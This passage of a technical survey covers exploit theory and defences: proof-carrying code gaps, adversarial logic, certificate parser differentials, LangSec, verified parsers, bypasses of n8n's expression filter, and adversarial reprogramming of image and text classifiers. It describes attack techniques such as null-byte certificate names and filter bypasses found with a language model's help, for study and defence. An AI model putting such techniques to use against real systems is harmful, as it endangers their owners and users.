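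Julien Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, argued that people wrongly took this for a guarantee that the program does only what its specification says. The original system checks that certain conditions hold at chosen points in the program, but not what else the program does between them. For example, if a policy requires a register to hold a valid address at one line, a program that reads someone's password just before that line and then restores the register would satisfy the same proof.

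Vanegue called this proof aliasing, meaning that two different programs satisfy one proof. A system that allowed only one program per proof, perhaps ignoring register names, would be ideal but too rigid to use, because even a harmless optimisation would invalidate the proof.

He also described where the extra computation can come from. A program's code consists of blocks that normally run from their first instruction to their last. An attacker who can jump into the middle of a block creates a new block from its final instructions, and many of the pieces used in return-oriented programming are made this way. An error that interrupts a block partway through also creates a new block. Vanegue added these fragments to the map of the program's possible paths and called the result the weird control-flow graph.

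Andrew Appel's later form of proof-carrying code leaves fewer gaps because its rules for each instruction also state what the instruction does not change. Vanegue thought an attacker could still exploit anything missing from its model of the machine. CompCert's memory model, for instance, could not then represent 31-bit fields packed into 32-bit numbers, which occur in ordinary C programs. The page-fault machine is an extreme example of such a gap.

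Vanegue recommended combining such proofs with cryptographic signatures, which show that nobody has altered the program. He did not fully define a weird machine, and he left a proof system that accounts for every use of a resource to future work.

### Proving that an attack exists

Most formal verification tries to show that a program has no errors of a certain kind, so it has to account for every run. But one real run is enough to prove that an attack works. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic is a system of rules for proving that a program has errors, and every error it derives can occur in a real run.

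Vanegue's *Adversarial Logic*, presented in December 2022, added an attacker to it. The program and the attacker run side by side, and the logic separately tracks the information available to each. The attacker learns only what the program sends and what can be deduced from it. The proof has to show that the attacker can reach a stated goal.

Vanegue's main example is a server with a secret number between 0 and 255. It tells each caller whether their guess was right, too high or too low. The attacker starts at 255 and halves the size of the step each time. If the secret is 160, the guesses are 255, 127, 191, 159, 175, 167, 163, 161 and 160. Nine guesses are always enough, while trying every number in turn can take as many as 256. The attacker's program printed in the paper adds one to each halved step, so with a secret of 160 it would alternate between 159 and 161 forever. The worked table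 in the appendix halves the steps exactly. His rules can also prove that the attack exists without running through all the guesses.

This server is insecure in its source code, since answering "too high" is part of the design. The attack would therefore not count as an exploit under Paykin and colleagues' definition. Adversarial logic can be used to derive the attack because it starts from the attacker's goal and needs no second language for comparison. But it cannot show that a program is safe, because failing to derive an attack does not prove that none exists.

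Raad, Vanegue and colleagues (2023), in *A General Approach to Under-Approximate Reasoning About Concurrent Programs*, extended the method to programs that use memory in complicated ways or do several things at once. They treat the attacker as another process running alongside the vulnerable program. Their rules can derive attacks that leak data, as with Heartbleed, and attacks that write outside a block of memory. They provide a theory for future tools to build on.

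Leaks often become visible only when you compare two runs with different secrets, which is why the timing attack on the password needed a definition covering many runs. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) presented the first logic for proving that a program is insecure by comparing runs this way. *Compositional Vulnerability Detection with Insecurity Separation Logic (Extended Version)* (2021) added rules for programs that allocate memory.

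Builders of automated tools now use "proof" in a more practical sense, closer to what Bratus and colleagues meant by calling an exploit a constructive proof. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of executable test. A proof of vulnerability shows a violation of a security property in isolation, for instance by making a program crash under a memory checker. A proof of exploitability shows that an attacker can do something specific to a deployed system, such as run code or read a file, and it may need to combine several flaws. Expert reviewers still have to judge whether a proof of vulnerability matters, because other defences may block the attack or the flaw may leak only a single byte.

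### Proving that an attacker cannot cause an error

By contrast, Parolini and Miné (2023), in *Sound Abstract Nonexploitability Analysis*, call a program nonexploitable if changing only the user's input can never change whether the program ends in an error. A program that divides 1 by a number the user supplies is exploitable, because the user can enter 0. If the number is random, the program may still fail, but it is nonexploitable because the user cannot influence whether it does. A program that always divides by zero is also nonexploitable, because it fails whatever the user does.

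They built a tool that checks this property automatically for a large part of the C language. It analyses which values each variable can take and which variables the user can influence. They ran it on 77 command-line programs from GNU Coreutils, for which an existing analyser had raised 4,715 alarms about possible errors. The tool proved that a user could not trigger 3,498 (74%) of them, and took about 15% longer than the ordinary analysis. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,217 are real errors, because people would have to inspect them to find out.

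The result is useful for deciding which alarms to look at first, but it covers less than Dullien's notion of an unexploitable program. The definition treats an error as the end of the run, but a program often keeps running after its memory is corrupted. A flaw triggered at random could pass Parolini and Miné's test and still put a program into a weird state while an attacker is sending it input.

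The test also does not cover attackers who can do more than supply input, such as flip a bit in memory. *Adversarial reachability for program-level security analysis* (2023) provides a framework for these cases. The usual analysis checks whether some input can bring a program to a bad state. The framework extends this to attackers who can also cause hardware faults, and checks whether the program is vulnerable or immune to one particular attacker.

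## Security certificates and the language of valid input

The database attack worked because the program that built the query and the database that answered it interpreted the same characters differently. In *PKI Layer Cake* (2009), Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson found a similar weakness in the certificates that protect web traffic. An attacker could request a certificate for a website they owned, and some browsers would accept it as valid for a bank's website.

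### One certificate, several names

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Without one, a browser could exchange encrypted messages with an attacker. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. The website's owner sends an authority a request containing the key and a list of labelled fields, such as country, organisation and Common Name. The Common Name holds the website's address and is the only field the authority can check, usually by emailing the registered contacts for that address. The browser then compares the certificate's Common Name with the address it is visiting.

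Nothing in the format limited a request to one Common Name. Suppose an attacker who owns badguy.com asks for a certificate with three: www.badguy.com, www.bank.com and an asterisk, which stands for any address. In 2009, different software read this request differently:

| Software | Common Names it used | Sites it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Programs calling OpenSSL's simplest function | The first | www.badguy.com |
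| Internet Explorer | All, except very broad wildcards | www.badguy.com and www.bank.com |
| Firefox | The last | Every site |

An authority that looked only at the first name would confirm that the attacker owned badguy.com and sign the certificate. An attacker who could also divert a victim's traffic could then impersonate the bank in Internet Explorer, or any site in Firefox.

Kaminsky and colleagues examined the browsers directly, but they inferred the authorities' behaviour from software that some authorities used. OpenSSL's documentation shows how to read every Common Name, but the library has an easier function that returns only the first. They found six open-source programs that used the easier function, including the download tool wget, and none that read every name.

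### How two parsers come to disagree

A parser is the part of a program that turns bytes into structured data. Two parsers can interpret a certificate differently even when it has only one obvious Common Name, because they can identify different fields as Common Names.

Each field's label is a series of numbers, and the label for a Common Name is 2.5.4.3. The later numbers in a label are encoded in base 128, with each byte holding one digit and a marker that shows whether more digits follow. The number 3 fits in one byte, but it can also be encoded in two with a leading zero, as 0 × 128 + 3. OpenSSL did not reject a request with the padded label, but displayed the field as one it didn't recognise, which an authority would ignore. Internet Explorer decoded the number as 3 and accepted the field as a Common Name.

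Very large numbers had the same effect. A 64-bit integer cannot hold 2⁶⁴ + 3, so the number wraps round to 3. OpenSSL, which can handle numbers of any size, did not recognize the label, but Internet Explorer read it as another Common Name.

A third trick put a zero byte inside the name, between "www.bank.com" and ".badguy.com". The certificate format stores the length of each name in front of it, so a zero byte is an ordinary character there, but in C it marks the end of the text. An authority that read the whole name would contact the owner of badguy.com, while Internet Explorer and Firefox stopped at the zero byte and read the name as www.bank.com. The researcher Moxie Marlinspike found this flaw independently.

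The standards mostly called for DER, a strict encoding that allows only one way to write each value. In practice, software produced something close to DER but accepted BER, a much looser encoding. Kaminsky and colleagues considered BER the encoding actually in use, because that was what the software accepted.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), Momot, Bratus and colleagues counted more than 20 such disagreements in the 2009 work and called them parser differentials. They cited a later case on Android phones, where one program checked the signature on an app package and another installed it. The two programs read the same package differently, so an attacker could get a phone to install something nobody had signed. The fix eventually included using the same parser for both steps.

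*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) turned the search for such cases into a general technique, the parse tree differential attack. A researcher gives the same input to two programs and compares the structures they build from it. Any difference is a possible vulnerability, and finding one usually leads to others with the same cause.

### Input as a formal language

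*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) explained these failures with formal language theory, which became the basis of LangSec. A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that determines which strings are in the set. The valid inputs of any program form a language, even if nobody has written down the rules. The program's input checks act as a recognizer for that language, and they often do it badly.

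Theorists sort languages into classes according to how powerful a machine is needed to recognize them:

| Class | Example | Machine needed | Can a computer always tell whether a string is valid? | Can it always tell whether two grammars accept the same strings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates such as 2009-08-05 | Finite-state machine | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Correctly nested brackets | Finite-state machine with a stack | Yes | Yes |
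| Context-free in general | Palindromes | The same, but able to guess | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Any string written twice in a row | Memory in proportion to the input | Yes | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Programs that eventually stop | Turing machine | No | No |

A finite-state machine has a fixed amount of memory, so it can check a date but can't match brackets nested beyond a certain depth. With a stack, the machine can add an item for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. To recognize palindromes, which read the same in both directions, it could store the first half on the stack and compare it with the second, but reading from left to right, it has to guess where the middle is. A language is deterministic context-free if a machine with a stack can recognize it without guessing.

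The certificate attacks depended on the question of whether two grammars are equivalent, meaning that they generate the same language. A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly. Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, but it is undecidable for context-free languages in general.

The standard proof that the equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable uses records of computations. For any computer program, one can write a context-free grammar that accepts every string except a complete and correct record of that program running and stopping. If the program never stops, no such record exists, so the grammar accepts every string. A procedure that could compare this grammar with one that accepts everything could therefore also be used to determine whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936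 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

Sassaman and colleagues' 2011 article is loose about some of the theory. They treat unambiguous grammars, which give each string only one structure, as equivalent to deterministic ones, but palindromes have an unambiguous grammar and no deterministic one. They also argue that validating database queries became hopeless once SQL was Turing-complete. That is true if validating a query means predicting everything it will do, but a computer can still check whether a query is well formed.

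### Keeping formats simple

Sassaman and colleagues drew two design principles from the theory. The first is that programs should treat computing power as a privilege and grant it to outsiders as sparingly as any other. If a format doesn't need nested structures, its designers should leave them out, and the parser should be no more powerful than the format requires. The second is that programs exchanging data can be secure together only if their parsers are equivalent. Designers should therefore choose formats that are deterministic context-free or simpler, because equivalence is decidable for them. JSON, a common format for nested data, came close to what the researchers wanted.

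*LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* sums up the advice on writing code as "Full recognition before processing!" A program should check the entire input against the grammar before it acts on any part of it. Many programs instead scatter small checks through the code that uses the data, an arrangement LangSec researchers call a shotgun parser. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of an invalid input, and its state is hard to determine.

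The theory supports the second principle less than it might seem to. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for every pair of parsers, but someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. Decidability does not make the comparison practical either, and Momot and colleagues accept that programmers could hardly use Sénizergues's method to check their code. They recommend generating the parser from the grammar with a tool, or writing it with a library such as Hammer so that its code closely follows the grammar. If both programs use parsers generated from the same grammar, nobody has to compare the parsers.

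### The dispute over Postel's principle

Full recognition conflicts with a well-known rule of Internet engineering. Around 1980, Jon Postel advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Independent programmers were working from imperfect specifications, and the rule helped their programs communicate.

*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) argues that people had misread the principle. Under an early version, programs should accept messages with technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". Under a 1989 version, they should assume that the network was full of malevolent senders. Whether a faulty message's meaning is clear depends on what other messages it could be confused with, so the paper argues that tolerance is safe only in formats that are easy to parse.

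The 1989 document gives an example of harmless tolerance. If a specification lists four error codes, a program should not fail when it receives a fifth. The code occupies a fixed amount of space, so an unknown value doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message. A wrong length field, however, makes the program misread everything after it. Sassaman and colleagues proposed a new rule, "Be definite about what you accept", and advised against length fields altogether.

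Eric Allman looked for a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011). Sassaman and colleagues replied that such a balance is possible only if the format is simple.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticised the principle for a different reason in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which represents the consensus of the Internet Architecture Board. They argued that tolerance eventually makes it harder for programs to communicate. If existing programs accept an error, new programs can make it without anyone noticing, and then every program has to accept it. For example, some web servers dropped a connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that client software had to arrange its messages to avoid the bug.

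Thomson and Schinazi wrote that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all situations, but did not conclude that every format must be narrow. A specification can allow many forms of input if it defines exactly what to do with each error. BGP, which Internet routers use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset the connection when it received an invalid update. Many routers responded less drastically, and a later document replaced the rule with a precise response to each kind of error. Thomson and Schinazi also assume that people can update the software, which is not true of every device.

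Both sides therefore object to programs guessing what a faulty message meant. LangSec would have the program reject the message. Thomson and Schinazi would also accept a written rule for handling it, and two parsers that follow the same rule will handle the message the same way.

### Seven kinds of input error

Momot and colleagues divided the mistakes that LangSec is meant to prevent into seven kinds, with real vulnerabilities as examples:

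| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | A web framework, Rails, forgot to filter dots from file paths, so users could reach other folders |
| Parser more powerful than it needs to be | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general programming language as queries |
| Format beyond deterministic context-free | Adobe Reader followed image commands that moved the drawing position outside the image |
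| Different interpretations of the same input | The certificate and Android attacks |
| Incomplete specification | An old encryption protocol did not say when a sender could leave part of a key unencrypted |
| One field with two uses | In a protocol for setting clocks, the field that named a key could also mean "no authentication required" |
| Accepting invalid input | In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL answered messages that were shorter than they claimed to be |

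They read the reports on all 47 vulnerabilities recorded in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016 and judged that avoiding the seven mistakes would have prevented 35 of them (74.5%). Shotgun parsing accounted for 13 and accepting invalid input for 11. LangSec could not have prevented the other 12 vulnerabilities, most of which were errors in the cryptography or in the coordination of simultaneous tasks.

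These judgements come from people who were promoting the approach and cover only one library, and nobody can test how a better-designed OpenSSL would have fared. But the numbers are large enough to be convincing on the general point that most of this cryptography library's failures were in reading its input.

None of the 47 in the survey came from a format that was too complex. The survey therefore supports checking input fully and rejecting what is invalid, but it does not support limiting input formats to deterministic context-free languages, which is the part of LangSec that relies most on theory. The evidence for that limit is individual cases, such as the Adobe Reader flaw.

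### Parsers with proofs

A verified parser comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts exactly the inputs its format description allows. EverParse, which Microsoft researchers helped develop, is the best-known tool for producing verified parsers. A programmer describes the format in a language that resembles C's type definitions, and EverParse generates C code that provably follows the description and accesses only the memory it is allowed to.

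Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, reported that formally proven parsers had been running in the Windows kernel for a year. The new parsers replaced handwritten ones, mostly in the networking part of Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running virtual machines, and covered nearly 100 message formats in four protocols.

*3DGen* (2024), which describes an AI-assisted way to generate such parsers, reports that specifying Microsoft's formats took 18 months and about 5,000 lines. Much of the work was finding out what the formats really were. The proof shows that the parser matches the description, but people still have to check that the description is right. The US defence research agency DARPA has also funded work on safer parsing of complicated document formats such as PDF, through its SafeDocs programme.

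EverParse also requires every format to be non-malleable, meaning that each value has only one encoding. Let *p* be the parser, and suppose that it reads the same value *v* from two inputs:

*p*(*b*₁) = (*v*, *n*₁) and *p*(*b*₂) = (*v*, *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bytes it used. Non-malleability means that *n*₁ = *n*₂ and that those bytes are identical in the two inputs. The padded certificate label breaks this rule, since one byte and two bytes both give the number 3. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) credits a project called ASN1\* with the first formal proof that DER, the strict encoding for certificates, gives each value a single form.

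Until recently, verified parsers in commercial use mostly handled flat messages. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) extended EverParse to CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON in which items can contain other items. A hostile sender could nest items so deeply that an ordinary parser would run out of stack memory, so they proved that their parser needs only a fixed amount of stack. The tool generates C and Rust code whose speed and memory use are competitive with those of unverified libraries. Before they could verify software for two standards based on CBOR, they had to adapt the standards' format descriptions to make them provably unambiguous.

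*VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for an encoding from the same family as the one used in certificates, and *CBCL* (2026) presents one for a deterministic context-free language in which AI agents exchange messages.

Many of these formats contain the length fields that Sassaman and colleagues advised against in 2012. A proof about one parser and one description does not need a general method for comparing grammars, so it can cover formats that LangSec's advice would rule out. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* also writes the security policy into the format description, so any request that parses correctly is one the sender is allowed to make.

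### Listing bad input

A grammar describes good input, and the program rejects everything else. Many filters instead list what is forbidden. *Weird Machine Compositors*, by Eilon Cohen and Ariel Fogel of the security vendor Pillar Security, follows the failure of one such filter in the workflow tool n8n over three months.

Users of n8n can write short JavaScript expressions, and the program that runs them also holds the passwords and keys for the services n8n connects to. To keep expressions away from these, a filter split each one into syntax elements and rewrote names that could refer to something outside the expression. The filter had rules for names directly inside 25 of the 72 standard types of syntax element, and it left names directly inside the other 47 types unchanged.

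Cohen and Fogel reported a way past the filter on 21 December 2025, and n8n fixed it within two days. On 24 December they reported another. In January n8n released nine security fixes, and on 7 February Cohen and Fogel reported a single expression that got past all nine because it took effect before any of the new checks ran. The company fixed that too. Each fix stopped the attack it addressed, but other researchers found further bypasses in the same period.

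The February bypass came from a systematic search in which Cohen and Fogel had a language model write test expressions for the syntax types that the filter did not handle. They estimated that covering all 47 types would take hours instead of months, so defenders can no longer count on attackers overlooking a gap.

The study confirms that one of the 47 gaps is exploitable and lists the other 46 as not individually tested, although another passage describes testing expressions for every unhandled type. Rules for all 72 types would not have prevented the 24 December bypass, because it used an ordinary function call, which the filter already handled.

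Cohen and Fogel recommend a short allowlist that permits only the syntax types workflows need and rejects all others. New JavaScript features would then stay blocked until someone decided to allow them. This applies LangSec's advice to a programming language, and it would have stopped the February attack if the list had left out the syntax type that attack used. However, an allowlist that included function calls would not necessarily have stopped the 24 December attack. The study also mentions that the evaluator expr-eval used an allowlist and was still vulnerable. Cohen and Fogel therefore consider it essential to also run expressions in an isolated environment, away from the stored passwords.

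They call the three rounds proof that such filters cannot work. Three rounds against one product cannot prove that, but the rounds closely match Dullien's cycle, in which defenders block one path and leave the weird machine in place.

### Harm from valid input

A recognizer checks whether an input has the right form, but an input of the right form can still make a program do something its designers never intended. The relocation entries that turned a program loader into a computer were valid. Momot and colleagues describe an attack through TrueType fonts, which contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. Once a separate flaw had corrupted memory, the font's program could change data in the operating system's kernel. Unlike FORCEDENTRY's developers, the attackers didn't have to build a computer out of drawing commands, because the font format already included one.

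Valid messages can also do harm through their order. In the server that released a secret after a downgrade, every message followed the protocol, and the error was in the state the server stored. Momot and colleagues suggest that the messages a program accepts should depend on the stage of the exchange, which would help only if the designers had thought of the downgrade.

Sassaman and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that a provably correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but does not make a system unexploitable. Attacks that use a hardware fault may need no invalid input. In the attack on Dullien's linked-list server, every request followed the server's rules, so a perfect recognizer would have accepted them all.

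## An image classifier made to do a different task

A recognizer offers no protection when every input is valid. An image classifier takes a grid of colour values and returns a label for the picture, and any grid of the right size counts as a picture. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made such classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits by putting each small picture inside a fixed coloured frame, without changing the classifiers. They compared the reprogrammed networks to weird machines, but noted that the attack works only inside the network and that "we do not gain access to the host computer".

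### One frame for every picture

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. Each neuron, the network's basic unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match a set of examples. The classifiers in this case were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to assign each image one of 1,000 labels.

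To make such a network count squares, Elsayed and colleagues put a 36-by-36-pixel picture of one to ten squares in the centre of a 299-by-299-pixel image. They assigned the network's first ten labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They trained only the frame around the picture, which they called an adversarial program.

The frame *F* and the finished image *X* are

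*F* = tanh(*W* ⊙ *M*)

*X* = *X̃* + *F*

*W* holds one adjustable number for each colour of each pixel. *M* is 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else, so multiplying *W* by *M* number by number (⊙) sets the centre to 0. The function tanh maps every result into the range −1 to 1, which the networks use for colour values. *X̃* is the small picture surrounded by zeros.

Training looks for the *W* that minimises

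−log Pr(*h*(*y*) | *X*) + λ‖*W*‖²

over labelled examples of the new task. The right answer for a picture is *y*, and *h*(*y*) is the ImageNet label assigned to it. The first term is 0 if the network gives that label a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The second term penalises large numbers in *W*, so that the frame does not merely fit the training examples. At each step, the computer works out how every number in the frame affects this total and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Counting squares took 60,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the network.

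The attacker needs the network's weights to train the frame, but not to use it. They paste each new picture into the same frame, submit it, and look up the answer that the returned label stands for. The network does nearly all the computing. Elsayed and colleagues imagined someone using an online photo service this way to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block spam accounts.

### How a constant frame changes the result

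In a purely linear network, every output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a frame that is the same for every picture could not make the network do something new. It would add a fixed amount to each output, which could favour one label over another but could not change how the outputs depend on the picture.

A frame can change how a network responds to the picture inside it if the network's neurons replace negative sums with zero. Suppose an output adds up two such neurons. The first neuron's sum is 3 for a picture of a one and 1 for a picture of a zero, and the second neuron's sums are the other way round. The total is 4 for both pictures, so the output can't distinguish them. If a frame lowers the second neuron's sum by 5, that neuron gives 0 for both pictures and no longer cancels the difference in the first. The total is then 3 for the one and 1 for the zero. In a linear network, the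 total would be −1 for both.

### Six ImageNet classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate frame for each network and task. Besides counting, they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on pictures that they had not used to train the frame:

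| Network | Counting squares | Digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
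| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

Computers could already read digits easily in 2018. The new result was that networks could do it without being trained to. The CIFAR-10 results were much weaker, about as good as those of a simple network without the special layers that image classifiers use.

One possible explanation is that digits resemble things in ImageNet photographs. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digits' pixels, which destroyed the shapes. They then trained new frames, and accuracy hardly changed.

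The attack also worked on a version of Inception V3 that its developers had hardened by adversarial training, a common defence in which the training data includes pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. The hardened network still classified 97.5% of digits correctly. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to photographs, whereas a frame can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Frames could also be small or nearly invisible, or hidden together with the digit inside an ordinary photograph, though accuracy was then lower.

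The last column is a control using untrained networks with random weights. If the frame alone produced the results, or if any large network would serve, these networks should have done as well as the trained ones. Five of the six did much worse. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, but they also suggested that poor scaling of the random weights could explain the gap.

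### Turning surnames into questions

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) uses a lookup table as the program because text has no colour values to adjust by small amounts. For each position in the new text, the program combines the table's entries for the five nearest symbols to select a word from the attacked network's vocabulary.

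In one experiment, the network sorted questions by the kind of answer they asked for, such as a person or a place, and the new task was to classify surnames as Dutch, Scottish, Polish, Korean or Portuguese. The program used words that the network already associated with each class. It turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off", which the network classified as a question about a location, the class that stood for Scottish. Names meant for the "human" class often became strings containing "Who".

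When Neekhara and colleagues had access to the weights, three types of network reached 97.0% to 99.7% accuracy on the surnames. When they could see only the label returned for each input, they trained the program by rewarding it for right answers, and accuracy was 81.0% to 93.5%. Untrained versions of the three networks reached 44.3%, 63.1% and 93.1%.

Unlike the frame, the lookup table responds to the input, and for this task it has nearly 400,000 entries, so it could be doing much of the classification itself. To check, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network with the same five-symbol window to classify surnames directly, and it reached only 71.5%. The comparison is inexact because a one-layer network with five outputs has far fewer adjustable numbers than the table, but the result makes it unlikely that the table was doing all the classification.

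### Networks with random weights

Englert and Lazić (2022) proved in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that a simple kind of network can be reprogrammed without training, although the poor results for untrained networks had suggested otherwise. The network has *d* inputs, one layer of *k* neurons that replace negative sums with zero, and an output that adds or subtracts each neuron's value. All its weights are random.

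The new task is to sort patterns of *d* positive or negative values, like black and white pixels, into two classes. Each class has one basic pattern, and the two are exact opposites. Each example is a copy of its class's basic pattern in which each value has flipped with probability ½ − τ. A smaller τ makes the copies noisier and the task harder.

The proof builds the program directly, without training:

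1. Divide the neurons into helpful ones, which push the output towards the right class on the basic patterns, and unhelpful ones, which push it the wrong way.
2. Choose the amount the program should add to each neuron's sum. This is 0 for helpful neurons and a suitable negative number for unhelpful ones.
3. Solve for a program that adds exactly these amounts. If *k* is no greater than *d*, a solution exists with probability 1, because there are at least as many inputs to adjust as sums to control.

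As in the example with two neurons, the program turns down the neurons that interfere. Englert and Lazić showed that a large enough *d* brings the expected accuracy as close to 100% as desired, as long as the patterns' values are not too large and the task is not too hard. If the number of neurons grows like the square root of *d*, for instance, 1/τ has to grow more slowly than the fourth root of *d*. The patterns can be noisier if the network is wider.

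They also proved that training can make reprogramming impossible. Suppose the original data are so cleanly separated that any two examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction, and examples of different classes are at right angles or further apart. If training continues forever, every neuron that still matters lines up with one of two directions, one for each class. A program can then shift the neurons' thresholds but can't make the network respond in the opposite direction. For a new task whose direction is at an angle α of more than 90° to the one the network has settled on, no program can be right more often than

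½ + ½ exp(−2*d*τ² cos² α).

With 10,000 inputs, τ = 0.05 and an angle of 120°, the limit is about 50.0002%, practically the same as a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the attacker fixes in advance which label stands for which class, so it doesn't cover an attacker who swaps the labels after seeing the task.

Englert and Lazić then returned to the realistic networks and found that much of the earlier failure came from how batch normalisation layers behave in untrained networks. These layers rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so the standard software fills in values that leave the numbers unchanged. Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random noise through each untrained network to record some averages, left the weights random, and trained programs to read digits. They enlarged each digit and blended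 it faintly into the program instead of using the program as a frame around it. Five of the six networks reached 88.8% to 91.8%, and the sixth reached 72.0%. Training the network therefore helps, but it matters much less for reading digits than the 2018 experiments suggested.

### From attack to everyday tool

Reprogramming has since become a low-compute way to adapt a large network without retraining it. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) lists uses of it in networks for images, sound, text and graphs. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) applies reprogramming to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It improves on earlier reprogramming methods across 11 benchmarks, with the largest gains where the classes are hard to tell apart.

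In the survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) treated putting a frame around an image, adding trained vectors to a model's internal representations and writing a prompt for a language model as forms of the same technique. In each case, the network stays fixed and someone changes the input or how they interpret the output. Ye and colleagues argued that the sensitivity to input that makes networks vulnerable to attack also makes them adaptable.

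Theory has moved in the same direction. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, considered the earlier proofs, including Englert and Lazić's, too restricted or too rough to explain why reprogramming works. Their analysis uses a matrix that records, for each pair of examples, how far an adjustment to the program that changes the output for one also changes it for the other. If λ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, the average squared error on the *N* training examples is at most

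(1/*N*) · σ/(σ + λ) · ‖*Y*‖²,

where *Y* contains the right answers and σ is a small constant. When λ is close to zero, some examples are nearly impossible to adjust separately, and the bound guarantees little. Chung and colleagues linked this eigenvalue to a similar one for the original network and used the link to explain why good networks are easier to reprogram. Their result also has strong assumptions, chiefly that the networks are extremely wide.

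The most informative recent experiment tested how much the input program contributes. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the program untrained at its starting values. They passed each labelled example through a frozen ImageNet classifier once and recorded all 1,000 output scores. They then used the averages and spread of those scores to calculate a formula for converting them into the new task's labels.

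Li and colleagues' method averaged 68.6% accuracy on twelve tasks with a small classifier, ResNet-18. Training a program for 200 passes through the data gave 56.3% when the researchers learned a formula for the scores along with it, and 27.2% when they assigned labels arbitrarily, as in the 2018 experiments. Training the program for 20 further passes raised Li and colleagues' average only to 69.3%. On most tasks, the network's ordinary response to the picture already contained the answer, and earlier methods had discarded most of that response by using only a few labels.

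The exception was house numbers photographed from the street, where the single pass reached 72.3% and the trained program with its learned formula reached 82.1%. The gap was much wider with a larger classifier, at 56.5% against 85.7%.

### What a weird state could be

Neither of the formal definitions of a weird machine was written for neural networks, and a reprogrammed classifier is a hard case for both.

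Dullien's definition compares a program's real states with an intended machine. The only machine that anyone has specified for a classifier waits for a picture, returns a label and waits again. Between picture and label, the network computes millions of activations (the numbers that its neurons pass on), but an outsider cannot interrupt this computation or send more input during it. These intermediate states are therefore all transitory in Dullien's sense. Afterwards the network is back where it started, with the same weights, so it has counted squares without ever being in a weird state.

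Even if the intended machine were defined to include the right label for each picture, the output "white shark" would not violate that definition, because the developers specified no right label for three squares in a coloured frame. If every wrong label on an ordinary photograph led to a weird state, Inception V3 would enter one for about 22% of its test photographs.

Looking inside the network doesn't help, because developers do not decide what individual neurons should do. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways. The designer of the three-state lock could say that a 9 in its memory had no meaning, but nobody can say that about an activation of 9 in a classifier.

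A statistical version of the definition might call a pattern of activations weird if ordinary photographs almost never produce it. The patterns produced by framed digits would probably qualify, but so might those produced by a child's drawing or an X-ray. An analyst would also have to choose which photographs count as ordinary and how rare a pattern must be, since the system's design would not determine either.

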